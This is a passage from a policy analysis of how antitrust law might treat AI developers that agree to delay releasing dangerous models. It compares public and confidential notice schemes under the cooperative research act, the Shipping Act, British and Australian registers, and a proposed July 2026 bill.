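None of these figures measures help with biological weapons, and the gap varies by subject. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's model scored 32 percent on difficult hacking challenges, while GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent. On FrontierScience, a test of expert-level scientific reasoning, the scores were 74 and 79 percent. A biology-related capability might therefore spread faster than the overall estimate suggests, although CAISI does not list FrontierScience among its held-out tests, so developers may have had a chance to prepare for it. An average can mislead even within one subject. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment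 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that this new Chinese model performed significantly below the most recent cyber-capable frontier models.

With a gap of four to nine months, the secret in the hypothetical notice, that Alder's model exceeded the threshold, would be worth hiding for roughly four to eleven months. If Alder could have released its model on March 1, followers who develop the capability on their own would have it between July and December. Followers who need to distill the released model would have to wait out the 60-day delay, so they would catch up between the end of August and the end of January. The delay would also use up half of a four-month lead over followers who don't depend on distillation, and a hostile state could work this out from the delay's length.

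Once followers catch up, the notice adds little to the danger, but the danger itself may be greater. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove the guardrails from open-weight models. A criminal could then ask such a model for help directly, without needing Alder's filing. Information about the security measures stops being useful to a thief at a different point, when Alder moves the model.

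### What published terms can do to competition

In October 1993, Denmark's Competition Council decided to publish the prices customers were actually paying individual companies for ready-mixed concrete. The companies had public list prices but gave customers confidential discounts averaging 25 to 31 percent. The Council hoped that customers would use the information to bargain for lower prices. Instead, average prices for two grades of concrete rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, while inflation was 1 to 2 percent, according to *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997).

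The clearest evidence comes from Aarhus, Denmark, where four plants supplied nearly the whole local market. The Council published their January 1994 prices on April 8. Between April and July, prices at the four plants rose by 20 to 25 percent. Early in the period, the plants' prices had differed from the average by as much as 30 percent, but by late 1995 they were all within about 2 to 4 percent of it. Before publication, a company could win a customer with a secret discount before its rivals noticed. Once the Council published the discounts, rivals could match them, so a company had less to gain by offering one.

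Albaek and colleagues considered whether a recovery in construction had caused the increase. Concrete output rose by almost 20 percent in 1994, but it was still below its 1991 level. In 1987, when output was more than 50 percent higher than in 1994, plants had used only about 41 percent of their capacity, so a capacity shortage in 1994 seems unlikely. Wages and energy prices barely changed, and cement became cheaper. The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group, because the researchers had no prices from regions where the Council did not publish them. The Council also refused to share its figures from before 1994. It ended publication in 1996, after conceding that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because actual prices had risen.

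Subscription prices for AI models are usually public, so a safety notice would not have quite the same effect on them. Release plans are more like the secret discounts. If Dogwood had planned to launch its model on March 20 because it feared Alder would launch first, it could read the notice and wait until late April or launch at a higher price. Dogwood would have made no agreement with anyone, so section 1 of the Sherman Act would not apply, but its customers would still be worse off.

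A rumor or a company's blog post might not have this effect, because Dogwood could not be sure it was true. Albaek and colleagues similarly note that members of the concrete industry's trade association would have had an incentive to misreport their discounts. A notification that companies must complete truthfully to keep their exemption would be much more credible. The government could reduce the risk by publishing the parties and the general purpose at once but withholding the exact end date until the delay is over. But customers would then find it harder to notice a delay that was going on too long.

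### The case for publishing most of it

Developers and governments already publish much of what a notice would contain. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It later publicized Mythos's ability to find software flaws while restricting access to the model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the lab. After these disclosures, Alder would reveal little by naming biology as the reason for its delay. The six risk categories in the July bill are also public, and knowing which one a notice fell into would not tell a reader how to cause harm.

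Officials can also exaggerate what attackers would gain. In June 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security urged regulators to keep reports of large telephone outages secret, fearing they would give terrorists a "virtual road map" to critical infrastructure. Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, replied that secrecy usually contributes only to a false sense of security. Thousands of customers would already know about a large outage, so secrecy would mainly keep the public from comparing phone companies' reliability.

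Companies also have a competitive reason to ask for too much secrecy. In later work, summarized in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire distinguished the security motive for secrecy from the competitive one. If the government let Alder hide every entry by citing danger, it would protect Alder's lead over Dogwood as well as the public.

Repeating a fact can do harm even if it is already public somewhere. *Protecting Sensitive Information* describes gathering information from open sources as an established intelligence practice, and an official notice would make that easier by putting scattered facts in one place. Information can also circulate among some people without reaching others, so a test result that every major developer has seen in private may still be new to a criminal. A reply to Swire on Shostack + Friends Blog distinguishes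 the public market for information from a restricted one, such as an official sharing group, and an underground one.

These objections are strongest for the detailed evidence and the security measures. They are weak for the parties and the general risk, especially if Alder has already announced that its model needs stricter safeguards. If the companies marked all eight fields as dangerous, an official would have good reason to return the notification and ask them to justify each marking.

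## A public summary with the full filing kept confidential

The United States has used a two-part filing of this kind since 1984. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC, but the public sees only their names and a general description of their work. Congress wrote the act for joint research and extended it to joint production in 1993 and to technical standards organizations in 2004. The act does not cover a coordinated delay, but Congress could copy its procedure in a law that does.

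### From the agreement to the notice

Filing is voluntary. Courts must judge any venture under the act by the rule of reason, whether or not its members file, but only members that file can limit the damages they may owe. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* gives them 90 days after signing a written agreement to notify both agencies. The notice must identify the parties and describe "the nature and objectives" of the venture. If the parties plan to make a product together, it must also give the nationality of each party and of anyone who controls it.

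Companies can file a notification by letter. According to the Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*, they should enclose a draft of the public notice and name someone who can approve the final text. They may also attach other documents. Under the department's staff manual, *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, companies largely decide how much detail to give.

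Department staff check the notification for possible antitrust problems worth investigating, and check whether it contains enough information for a public notice. They prepare the notice even if they also open an investigation. They then send the text to the companies, which have two working days to object. According to the manual, Congress did not want competitors to see confidential details. If the two sides cannot agree, the companies may withdraw the notification before publication, in which case they get no protection and the public learns nothing.

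The government has 30 days from receiving a notification to publish the notice in the *Federal Register*. The limit on damages takes effect on publication, or after 30 days if the government is late. Anyone who sues after that over conduct "within the scope of a notification" can recover only actual losses, plus interest and legal costs. The limit also applies to state attorneys general and to claims under state antitrust law. In the earlier example of the chatbot subscribers, interest at 4 percent for three years would add about $2.4 million to the $20 million judgment. Companies that wait until the 90th day to file risk a suit for treble damages in the meantime, because the limit depends on when the plaintiff sues rather than when the conduct took place.

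Under the U.S. Code, everything in the notification that is not in the notice is exempt from FOIA. Agencies may make it public only in a court or administrative proceeding, under a protective order. Because the rule covers the whole filing, no official has to decide which passages are dangerous. But the secrecy has no end date, and it extends to whatever the agencies learn while investigating the venture for antitrust violations.

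Filing also helps plaintiffs less than companies might fear. In court, the fact that a company filed is admissible only to show that it qualifies for the lower damages, so plaintiffs need other evidence to prove a violation.

### What the public learns

In January 2022 the AI Infrastructure Alliance, a group of mostly small AI companies, filed under the act. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2022) lists its 13 members and their home cities. Its only description of their work is that they will "support and promote the development of standards" in artificial intelligence and machine learning. A competitor could not tell from this description which standards the members had in mind, or whether customers would later demand them.

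The government publishes names even when the subject is weapons. The Department of Justice's 2018 notice for the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Consortium names more than 90 companies, universities and other organizations. It describes their field in broad phrases, such as "Ensuring nuclear deterrence." A spy could guess some members' roles from their usual business, since they include a vaccine company and a tent maker. But with so many members, membership reveals little about any one of them. It would reveal much more in a coordinated delay, which might have three members.

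Ventures must report changes in membership within 90 days, so readers can follow who joins and leaves. The Department of Justice's 2023 notice for the weapons consortium lists ten arrivals and four departures. These updates can name individuals as well as companies. MLCommons, an AI industry group, added 23 members in an update that the department published in August 2025, including 15 individuals listed with their home cities. A similar notice for a group working on dangerous capabilities would give a hostile state a list of people to recruit or threaten.

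The government does not reliably publish within the 30-day deadline. It published the MLCommons update 13 days after receiving it, but took 40 days to publish the weapons consortium's first notice, 64 days for the AI Infrastructure Alliance's first notice, and 118 days for one of the alliance's later updates. These cases are too few to establish how often the government is late. Late publication makes the public wait longer but doesn't harm the companies, because their protection begins after 30 days anyway.

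Even if everyone met the deadlines, the schedule would be too slow for a short delay. Alder, Birch and Cedar, the three developers in the hypothetical notification, signed their agreement on March 1 and planned to hold back their models until April 30. Under the act's timetable, they could file as late as May 30 and the government could publish as late as June 29, two months after the delay had ended. Such a lag matters less for a research venture that lasts for years.

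### Why companies tell the government more than the public

The limit on damages gives companies a reason to describe their plans fully in the confidential filing. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar notified the government only that they would test models together, and then agreed to delay a release. The notification would not cover the delay, so the companies would face treble damages if subscribers sued over it. The public notice does not have to be as detailed as the filing, so the companies can protect themselves without revealing the details to competitors or criminals. If a new law removed all liability for conduct described in the filing, they would have even more to lose by leaving something out.

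However, companies can satisfy this incentive with a broad description. If the three developers notified the government of "cooperation on the safety of advanced AI models," they could later argue that this covered almost anything, including an agreement to hold back a cheap coding model. According to the department's manual, protection depends on an adequate notification. But a court may not decide what is adequate until years later, if someone sues, and staff may accept a description general enough to cover conduct that nobody has mentioned. A law could reduce this problem by requiring notifications to include specific details, such as the test that triggers a delay, the delay's maximum length and the conditions for ending it.

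The agencies may investigate a venture, but the limit on damages can take effect without their approval, so a published notice does not mean that anyone in government has found the agreement justified or harmless. A competitor also cannot ask a court to order a fuller notice, because the act bars judicial review of what the agencies do, or fail to do, with a notification.

Companies also cannot keep their names secret and still get the lower damages. Alder might be willing to tell the government that it has a dangerous model but not want a hostile state to find out. To keep its name secret, it would have to withdraw the filing and risk treble damages. The rule makes more sense for most research ventures, because publishing their members' names rarely endangers anyone.

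### Shipping lines, exporters and Britain's closed register

Other laws divide the public and confidential parts differently. Two American systems and a former British one show what a legislature could change.

| System | Open to the public | Confidential | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative research act | Names and general area of work | The rest of the notification | No approval needed |
| Shipping Act | The agreement itself | Supporting information and comments | Usually a wait of at least 45 days |
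| Export trade certificates | Applicants' names and a description of their conduct | Other information they submit | Approval by two departments, normally decided within 90 days |
| British register, until 2000 | Names and terms | Anything placed in a closed section | Registration was a duty and did not itself grant an exemption |

The Shipping Act lets ocean carriers make agreements that would ordinarily be among the clearest antitrust violations, such as fixing rates, sharing revenue and limiting how much cargo they carry. In return, the U.S. Code's *Title 46—Shipping* requires them to file a "true copy" of the agreement with the Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates ocean shipping. The antitrust laws do not apply to the agreement once it takes effect. Under the Commission's rules in *Title 46* of the federal regulations, public notice of the agreement must summarize it and invite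 comments, and anyone can inspect the agreement at the Commission's offices.

The carriers' supporting information and outsiders' comments stay confidential, although the U.S. Code allows Congress to see both. Confidential comments could be useful in the AI industry, where a startup that depends on a large developer's model may hesitate to criticize that developer openly. But commenters have no right to a reply, and the rules keep them out of any negotiations between the Commission and the carriers.

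If this law applied to the hypothetical agreement, the companies' drafting would largely determine what became public. A clause stating that Alder keeps its model at one site with 40 authorized employees would be public in the agreement itself but confidential in a supporting document. The companies could use supporting documents to protect dangerous details, but also to hide terms that would alarm customers. The Shipping Act limits the hiding of terms by requiring certain ones in agreements that set up conferences, which are formal groups of carriers. Such an agreement must state its purpose, admit any willing carrier on reasonable and equal terms, and let members leave without penalty. An AI law could similarly require the agreement itself to include the conditions for joining and for ending a delay.

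Export trade certificates address the lack of a substantive test more directly. Since 1982 exporters have been able to ask the Secretary of Commerce to certify joint conduct in foreign trade. The U.S. Code requires a public notice within ten days of receiving an application, naming the applicants and describing their planned conduct. The applicants must then show that their plan will not substantially reduce competition in the United States or unreasonably affect prices there. They must also show that they will not treat competing exporters unfairly and that the exported goods are unlikely to be resold in the United States. The Secretary can issue a certificate only if the Attorney General agrees.

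Under the U.S. Code, anyone aggrieved by the decision has 30 days to challenge it in court. A certificate prevents ordinary antitrust suits over the conduct it specifies, but people harmed by that conduct can still sue for their actual losses if the conduct fails the tests for a certificate. The court presumes that certified conduct passes, and plaintiffs who lose on that point must pay the company's legal costs. A small developer shut out of a safety agreement would therefore have a remedy, but pursuing it would be expensive.

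The export law is less suited than the cooperative research act to protecting dangerous information. It exempts applicants' submissions from FOIA, so the government may refuse requests for them. But its ban on disclosure by officials covers only confidential commercial or financial information whose release would harm the company that supplied it. A description of how to misuse a model might harm other people without harming the company. The cooperative research act forbids agencies to publish any unpublished part of a filing, whatever kind of harm might follow.

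Britain's *Restrictive Trade Practices Act 1976* was more precise. It required companies to register the names of the parties and "the whole of the terms" of agreements restricting competition. Anyone could inspect the register for a fee, but a government minister, the Secretary of State, could move information into a closed section if publishing it would be "contrary to the public interest." The minister could do the same for information about secret manufacturing processes, the location of mineral deposits and similar matters if publishing it would substantially damage a company's legitimate business interests.

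From January 1995, the *Restrictive Trade Practices Act 1976* as amended allowed the minister to keep secret any information that would do such damage, unless publishing it was in the public interest. The public's need to know could therefore override a company's wish to protect its business, but information stayed secret if publishing it was against the public interest. If Alder claimed that its end date was both dangerous and commercially sensitive, an official applying this rule would have to decide which it was.

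The British law also allowed regulations to leave out prices and other details that only defined how a restriction applied in a particular case. An AI register could likewise publish that a delay ends when safeguards reach an agreed standard but leave out the 99 percent figure. The British law's main weakness was that what was kept closed depended on the minister's opinion. The public could not read the closed section, so it was poorly placed to argue that anything there should be open.

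Australia gives its regulator, the ACCC, less discretion over some material. If a party asks, the *Competition and Consumer Act 2010* requires the ACCC to leave secret formulas, secret processes and current production costs off its public register of notifications. The ACCC's *Guidelines for excluding confidential information from the public register* (2026) also allow other interested parties to request exclusions. An AI law could list exploit code and the location of model files in the same way. Companies would know in advance what was safe to file, but a list could not anticipate every new danger. It would also need to cover facts that are dangerous without being secret, such as which published laboratory method a model can help with.

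### The notice for Alder, Birch and Cedar

Suppose Congress extended the cooperative research act's procedure to coordinated delays, and the three developers filed on March 8. They might propose this notice, and the department would probably accept it:

> On March 8, the Model Safety Group notified the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission of its membership and objectives to limit its members' liability for antitrust damages. The members are Alder, San Francisco, CA; Birch, Seattle, WA; and Cedar, Austin, TX. The group's general area of planned activity is testing advanced AI models and coordinating measures to reduce risks to public safety.

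The notice leaves out most of the dangerous information, including any mention of biology, Alder's test results, the isolated computing cluster or the 99 percent standard. A criminal would learn almost nothing from it, and a thief would still have to find out where the model was.

A hostile state would learn which three companies were working together and roughly when they started. Companies have 90 days to file, so these three must have signed between early December and March 8. The state could not be sure that they were delaying anything, since "coordinating measures" might mean agreeing on how to report jailbreaks.

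How much the state could infer from a notice would depend on which other agreements produced similar ones. In the earlier calculation, a notice of a coordinated delay raised its estimate that a developer had reached the dangerous capability from 20 to 75 percent. If developers also filed notices in the same words for routine joint testing, the state might expect a notice 75 percent of the time if a developer had the capability and 45 percent of the time if none did. Out of 100 such situations, 51 would produce a notice, and a developer would have the capability in 15 of those, so seeing a notice would raise the estimate only to about 29 percent.

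This protection disappears if the law requires notifications only for delays, as the July 2026 bill does. Readers would know that any notice the government published concerned a delay, however vague the wording. To hide the delay, the law would also have to require notifications for ordinary cooperation, which would mean more paperwork for companies that only wanted to compare test results.

A vague notice would be much less useful to customers and journalists. They could see that three named competitors were cooperating, but not that the companies had promised to delay anything or when the promise expired. If all three released nothing until August, an outsider could not tell that they had waited three months past the agreed date.

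One more sentence in the summary would help: "The members may temporarily postpone the release of models that exceed an agreed safety threshold." Customers would learn what kind of restriction to look for without learning the test results or the end date. Dogwood, the developer outside the group, would also learn that its competitors might be slow to release new models. Whoever drafts the law has to decide whether informing customers about the restriction justifies giving Dogwood that information.

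### Is AI safety work too fast and informal for this?

Schnabel and Crane argue in Just Security that companies generally cannot use the cooperative research act's notification process for AI safety. Researchers may need to warn their counterparts at another company before an attacker exploits a weakness, and a formal contract is often unhelpful or inappropriate for such warnings. Without a written agreement, the companies have nothing to notify under the act. The time legal review takes may also discourage a busy researcher from seeking permission. Schnabel and Crane have a stake in the question because their organization, the Law Reform Institute, advised the sponsors of the July bill and supports it.

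Their objection is strongest against systems that make companies wait for protection. Under the U.S. Code, a shipping agreement normally takes effect no earlier than 45 days after filing. If Alder, Birch and Cedar had filed under this rule on March 1, their protection would have begun on April 15, with only 15 days of the delay left. The Commission can shorten the wait, but not to less than 14 days after the public notice. An export certificate cannot take effect within 30 days of the notice, even in an urgent case. Either wait would be too long for researchers who had just discovered a jailbreak that worked on every company's models.

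The cooperative research act is faster than this. Companies can start work as soon as they sign an agreement, then file a short letter, although they remain exposed to treble damages until the notification takes effect. They can also sign a standing agreement before any emergency and work within it for years. MLCommons, for example, filed its original notification in 2020, and its August 2025 update reported only changes in membership. If the three developers had set up a similar group in advance, a researcher at Alder could have called one at Birch the same day, provided the filing covered exchanging test results.

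Congress could also allow for informal agreements. The Shipping Act covers oral ones, as long as the carriers file a complete, detailed memorandum. An AI law could let companies act on an agreement made by phone and file the memorandum within a few days. Filing would still be a burden if researchers talked every day, so it would make sense to require a memorandum only for agreements that restrict what a company develops or releases, and to cover ordinary exchanges of information with one standing notification.

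A coordinated delay is more formal than a warning between researchers. Competitors that give up revenue for two months will want to know what counts as a dangerous model, how long they must wait and what happens if one of them breaks the agreement. They will probably put these terms in writing, and their lawyers will read them. Schnabel and Crane support the July bill, including its notification rule for delays, so even their position allows for some paperwork in urgent safety work.

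A standing agreement would also make the public notice safer, because the notice's date would no longer suggest when a model had failed a test. A hostile state would learn only that three developers had a plan for dangerous models. Customers would also learn of the plan, but they would need another way to find out when the companies were using it.

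## A notice that only the Justice Department sees

The AI bill that lawmakers introduced in July 2026 would require companies to tell the Justice Department before they delayed a model together. The department would have to keep that information from the public, so customers would not get even a vague notice.

Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Senate version, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105). Representatives Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 9914, on the same day.

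### How the exemption would work

Companies could exchange information about a covered risk, or help each other deal with one, without notifying anyone. If a researcher at Alder found a jailbreak that also worked on Birch's models, Alder could tell Birch at once or lend it software and staff. Birch could use the information only for security, and would need reasonable internal controls to keep it from, say, its sales team. This part of the bill expressly does not permit price-fixing, market division, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information.

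Before a coordinated delay, the companies would have to send a written notice to the Assistant Attorney General who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The notice would have to detail the specific risk and "the scope of the proposed restriction." The restriction could apply to almost any stage from a model's training to its everyday use.

If Alder, Birch and Cedar filed only what the bill requires, their notice would describe the risk (help with making a biological weapon), the restriction (no release of models above the threshold) and probably how long the restriction would last. They could leave out more dangerous details, such as Alder's test results and the location of its computing cluster. The remaining information would mainly help Dogwood plan its own releases and let a hostile state infer that one of the three had probably reached the capability.

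The agreement's "exclusive purpose" must be to reduce covered risks, although the bill allows an "insubstantial part" to serve other purposes. If someone sues, the companies must prove this purpose and their good faith by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that both are more likely than not. They might struggle to persuade a jury if an Alder executive had written that the delay would also give the company time to catch up on chatbot features.

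Under the July bill, companies owe nothing if they prove their case and face treble damages if they don't. In the earlier example of the chatbot subscribers, the judgment would be zero or $60 million. A law that only limited damages, like the cooperative research act, would set it at $20 million. If the plaintiffs were otherwise certain to win, the July bill would cost the companies less on average than a damages limit as long as their defense had less than a one in three chance of failing.

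The bill's list of forbidden conduct, which includes market division and boycotts, applies only to information sharing. Suppose Alder agreed to hold back its coding models and Birch its biology models, leaving each company with a market to itself. The bill would not automatically rule out this agreement, so a court would have to decide whether security was its exclusive purpose.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a delay if the companies failed to prove their purpose and good faith. Even with that proof, the court could stop the delay if the Attorney General showed that it was reasonably likely to increase security risks overall. This might happen if the delayed model was also the best tool for finding flaws in hospital software. Harm to competition would not be enough, so a good-faith delay that reduced security risks slightly and cost customers a great deal would remain legal.

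### What the bill leaves out

The bill does not provide for a public summary, so outsiders would not learn the companies' names or how many notices the department had received. It also has no waiting period, so the companies could begin the delay immediately after sending the notice. They would not need anyone's approval, and the department would not have to reply.

The department would have to withhold the notice indefinitely, although the earlier estimates of how quickly followers catch up suggest that hiding Alder's capability would be worthwhile for less than a year. The bill also does not require the department to report to Congress, or the companies to report that a delay has ended. To extend a 60-day delay to 120 days, the companies would presumably need to file a new notice, because the first one described a narrower restriction.

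Each of the American systems described earlier has at least one check that the July bill lacks, such as a public notice, a waiting period or an approval.

The bill would also keep agreements secret when they reveal nothing dangerous. In Just Security, Schnabel and Crane describe an executive order that called for a voluntary 30-day government review of new models. Several companies might want to give officials more time but fear losing customers if they waited alone. If they agreed to allow 60 days, that would be a coordinated delay, and they would have to notify the department. Publishing the agreement would reveal nothing useful to criminals. Schnabel and Crane also suggest that companies might limit early access to trusted partners in order to slow distillation by Chinese developers. The details of that agreement would be more sensitive because they could show which company's model was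 easiest to access.

### The June amendment

Latta had proposed a similar exemption a month earlier in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026). Companies would have notified both the Attorney General and the FTC, under the same secrecy rule.

A second agency might notice something the first had missed. If each had a 60 percent chance of recognizing a collusive agreement and they worked independently, at least one would recognize it 84 percent of the time. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the president appoints the leaders of both agencies and they may miss the same things. Adding a second agency would also increase the risk of a leak. If each had a 2 percent chance of leaking a notice, the combined chance would be about 4 percent.

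Latta's version would also have given either agency the power to end the companies' exemption by determining that they were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts." Private plaintiffs could then have sued over the same conduct. The amendment did not provide for a hearing or make clear whether the companies would also lose protection for what they had done before the determination. The FTC chair had publicly expressed suspicion of such exemptions, so the companies' lawyers might have hesitated to rely on one.

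The July bill removes this uncertainty by leaving the decision to a court. But it also removes the FTC from the process, and its test is about security, whereas the earlier test included harm to competition. These changes make the exemption more dependable for companies and give the Justice Department less reason to examine how a delay affects customers.

The July bill also differs from Latta's amendment by expressly covering agreements to delay or limit a model. The amendment protected exchanges of information and assistance to coordinate a delay, so a plaintiff could have argued that it did not protect the delay itself.

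### The cybersecurity law behind the bill

The drafters took their model from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies were reluctant to share information about cyber threats with competitors because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies announced that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing. Congress passed the act 20 months later. According to Schnabel and Crane, the act may not have changed much about what antitrust law permitted, but it made companies far more certain of their legal position.

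This precedent supports the information-sharing half of the July bill better than the half on delays, because the 2015 act does not let companies agree to hold back products. Schnabel and Crane acknowledge that a coordinated delay may be illegal per se, so exempting it would permit something new.

Even the information-sharing half of the July bill is looser than the 2015 act in one respect. The bill's list of forbidden conduct omits two items that are on the act's list: exchanging customer lists and exchanging information about future competitive planning. Omitting customer lists is reasonable, since companies may need to compare suspicious accounts to catch someone who is distilling their models. Omitting future plans is more concerning. If Alder told Birch that it would not release its model until May because the safeguards needed work, Birch might decide on its own to wait too. Customers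 would then have fewer models to choose from, even though no one had notified the department, much as Danish concrete buyers paid more once suppliers could see each other's prices.

The July bill takes its FOIA language almost word for word from the 2015 act. Under both, the government must treat the information as "voluntarily shared" and withhold it from the public "without discretion" under Exemption 3. But the July bill allows the government to use a notice only for injunctions, while the 2015 act lets federal agencies share cyber threat information with each other and use it for several listed purposes, including responding to a specific threat of death or serious injury. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes a structure through which the government collects and distributes threat information.

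The latest extension keeps the 2015 act in force only until December 11, 2026 (Alger, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, 2026). The act lapsed at the end of September 2025 (DWT, *Cybersecurity information sharing act expires*, 2025), and Congress then revived it briefly. In February 2026 a spending law renewed it retroactively (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*), changing only the expiry date (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity information sharing act of 2015 reauthorized through september 2026*).

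If the 2015 act lapses again, that could create doubt about an AI law based on the July bill, which borrows its definitions of "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity" from the act. A court would probably still apply the definitions as Congress wrote them, but the drafters could remove the doubt by copying the definitions into the bill. The borrowed definition of "antitrust laws" also covers state antitrust laws only to the extent that they are consistent with federal law. The July bill adds that laws are consistent "to the extent they do not conflict," which leaves open whether a state law stricter than the federal one counts as consistent.

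### How merger filings differ

Companies planning a large merger also send the government confidential information about their business. Under the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976, they must notify both the Justice Department and the FTC, and usually wait 30 days before completing the deal. The filings are exempt from FOIA, and the agencies may make them public only where relevant to a court or administrative proceeding. However, the act expressly allows disclosure to Congress and its committees.

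| | July bill | June amendment | 2015 act | Merger filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What companies report | Coordinated delays | Coordinated delays | Cyber threats, if they choose to | Large mergers |
| Who receives it | Head of the Antitrust Division | Attorney General and FTC | Federal agencies | Justice Department and FTC |
| Wait before acting | None | None | None | Usually 30 days |
| Government use | Injunctions | Injunctions | Cybersecurity and other listed purposes | Antitrust enforcement |
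| Disclosure to Congress | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Reports on how the act works | Expressly preserved |

Secrecy also harms the public less in mergers, because companies usually announce a large merger themselves. Customers and competitors can then complain while the agencies are reading the confidential documents. Alder, Birch and Cedar would not have to tell anyone outside the department about a delay.

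### Who could see or use a notice

The Justice Department may lack the expertise to judge a notice from Alder, Birch and Cedar. To stop a good-faith delay, the Attorney General must show that the delay would probably increase security risks, and antitrust lawyers and economists are poorly equipped to show that. They might want to consult CAISI, the government center that tests AI models. Under the July bill, a notice may be "used solely for the purpose of section 4," the section on injunctions. The department could probably show the notice to CAISI, because consulting experts about a possible injunction would serve that purpose and the bill does not limit which officials may read the notice. But a cautious official might refuse without a clause that expressly allowed it.

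CAISI's experts could do little else with what they read. If the notice revealed that a common training method gives models dangerous biology skills, CAISI could not use it to warn Dogwood or the officials who prepare for biological attacks, because that would not serve the purpose of section 4. The restriction also covers derived information that would reveal the substance of the notice, so CAISI could not avoid it by writing its own summary. Alder could give the warning itself under the information-sharing half of the bill, but it would not have to.

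Read literally, the same words would also prevent prosecutors from using a notice in a criminal case, even if it described an agreement to fix prices, so they would have to rely on other evidence. The words could hurt the companies too. Alder, Birch and Cedar qualify for the exemption only if they gave notice, so in a private lawsuit they would want to show the court what they had filed. They couldn't, because a private lawsuit is not an injunction proceeding under section 4. Congress could settle this by adding one sentence to the law. Without it, a court would probably decide that the restriction binds only the government, because otherwise companies could lose the exemption for lack of evidence that the law forbade them to use.

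The bill does not mention access for Congress. FOIA expressly gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, and the July bill requires the department to withhold notices only from "the public." But a department that wanted to refuse a committee's request could cite the restriction on use, because congressional oversight is not an injunction proceeding. The committee could then issue a subpoena and negotiate, perhaps for months. Adding to the bill the merger law's sentence preserving disclosure to Congress would avoid most of this dispute.

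State attorneys general would probably not see a notice. In 1985 two federal appeals courts held that the FTC could not give merger filings to state attorneys general, even for antitrust enforcement. The July bill's secrecy rule is at least as strict. A state official could sue on behalf of residents who had paid for a delayed model, but would first have to learn of the agreement some other way.

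Private plaintiffs would have the same difficulty. The bill preserves their right to sue over conduct that is not exempt, but they would first have to notice that three companies had stopped releasing models, or hear about the agreement from an employee or a leak. Under *Twombly*, a court would dismiss a case based only on the companies' similar behavior. If a case survived, the companies would have to reveal the agreement to claim the exemption. Plaintiffs could also demand the companies' own copies of the notice, because exemption from FOIA does not by itself protect a record in a lawsuit.

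They might find out only after the four-year limit on damages suits has expired. If they then argued that the companies had concealed the delay, the companies could answer that they had reported it to the government as Congress required.

The companies could publish the notice themselves, because FOIA governs federal agencies and nothing in the bill forbids a company to release its own document. A publicly traded company might even have to tell investors about a delay that would cost it a large part of its revenue. But voluntary publication could mislead people in a way that officials could not correct. If Alder announced that the agreement covered only models with dangerous biology skills, and the notice also restricted cheap coding models, the department could not release the notice to correct the claim. The bill has no exception even when all the companies agree to release the notice.

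An injunction lawsuit might make some of the notice public, since court records are normally open. Unlike the cooperative research act, the July bill does not require a protective order, so the department would presumably ask the judge to seal the notice. The judge would then have to weigh the danger of releasing it against the public's right to follow the case.

### How much depends on one office

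Schnabel and Crane consider it "highly unlikely" that companies could abuse the exemption, citing the burden of proof, the internal controls, the notice and the possibility of an injunction. These are real constraints, because a company that used safety as a pretext would risk treble damages and would have to persuade a court of its purpose while plaintiffs searched its emails for evidence of a different one.

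But the burden of proof matters only if somebody sues. The bill relies on lawsuits to deter abuse but hides the information that would help people bring them. A company that expected nobody to discover its agreement would have less reason to worry about proving good faith. The Antitrust Division would be the only outsider certain to know about a delay.

The drafters' argument about speed is stronger. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion, but Schnabel and Crane point out that these procedures often take months. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, has testified that antitrust concerns kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. Under the July bill, the members could start that discussion immediately without notifying anyone.

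Speed does not require secrecy, however, because the department could publish a short notice the day after receiving it, or a month later, without making the companies wait. The better argument for confidentiality is that it encourages candor. Alder would describe its model's biology skills more fully if Dogwood could not read the description, and might not file at all if it expected the department to publish everything. Candor is a good reason to keep details confidential, but a weaker reason to hide the companies' names. Hundreds of research ventures have let the government publish their members' names, though most had less to fear from publicity.

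Critics doubt that Congress should grant an exemption at all. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* calls the companies' request a "ruse" (Hanley and Rao, 2026). The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller is less hostile to the companies, but argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law lets them cooperate more than the debate suggests. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey opposed a statutory exemption and preferred guidance from the agencies, which officials can update as the technology changes. Schnabel and Crane also want guidance, but as a first step.

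Some of the experts also doubted the agencies. One thought business review letters would suit the problem, but added, "I only wish I had more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better." Another argued that weighing competition against other benefits was beyond the agencies' "remit and expertise." That objection has some force against the July bill, because the Antitrust Division would have to work out whether a delay made the world more dangerous. The Division could borrow technical staff if the restriction on use allowed it, but the bill provides no money for them and does not require anyone with technical training to read a notice.

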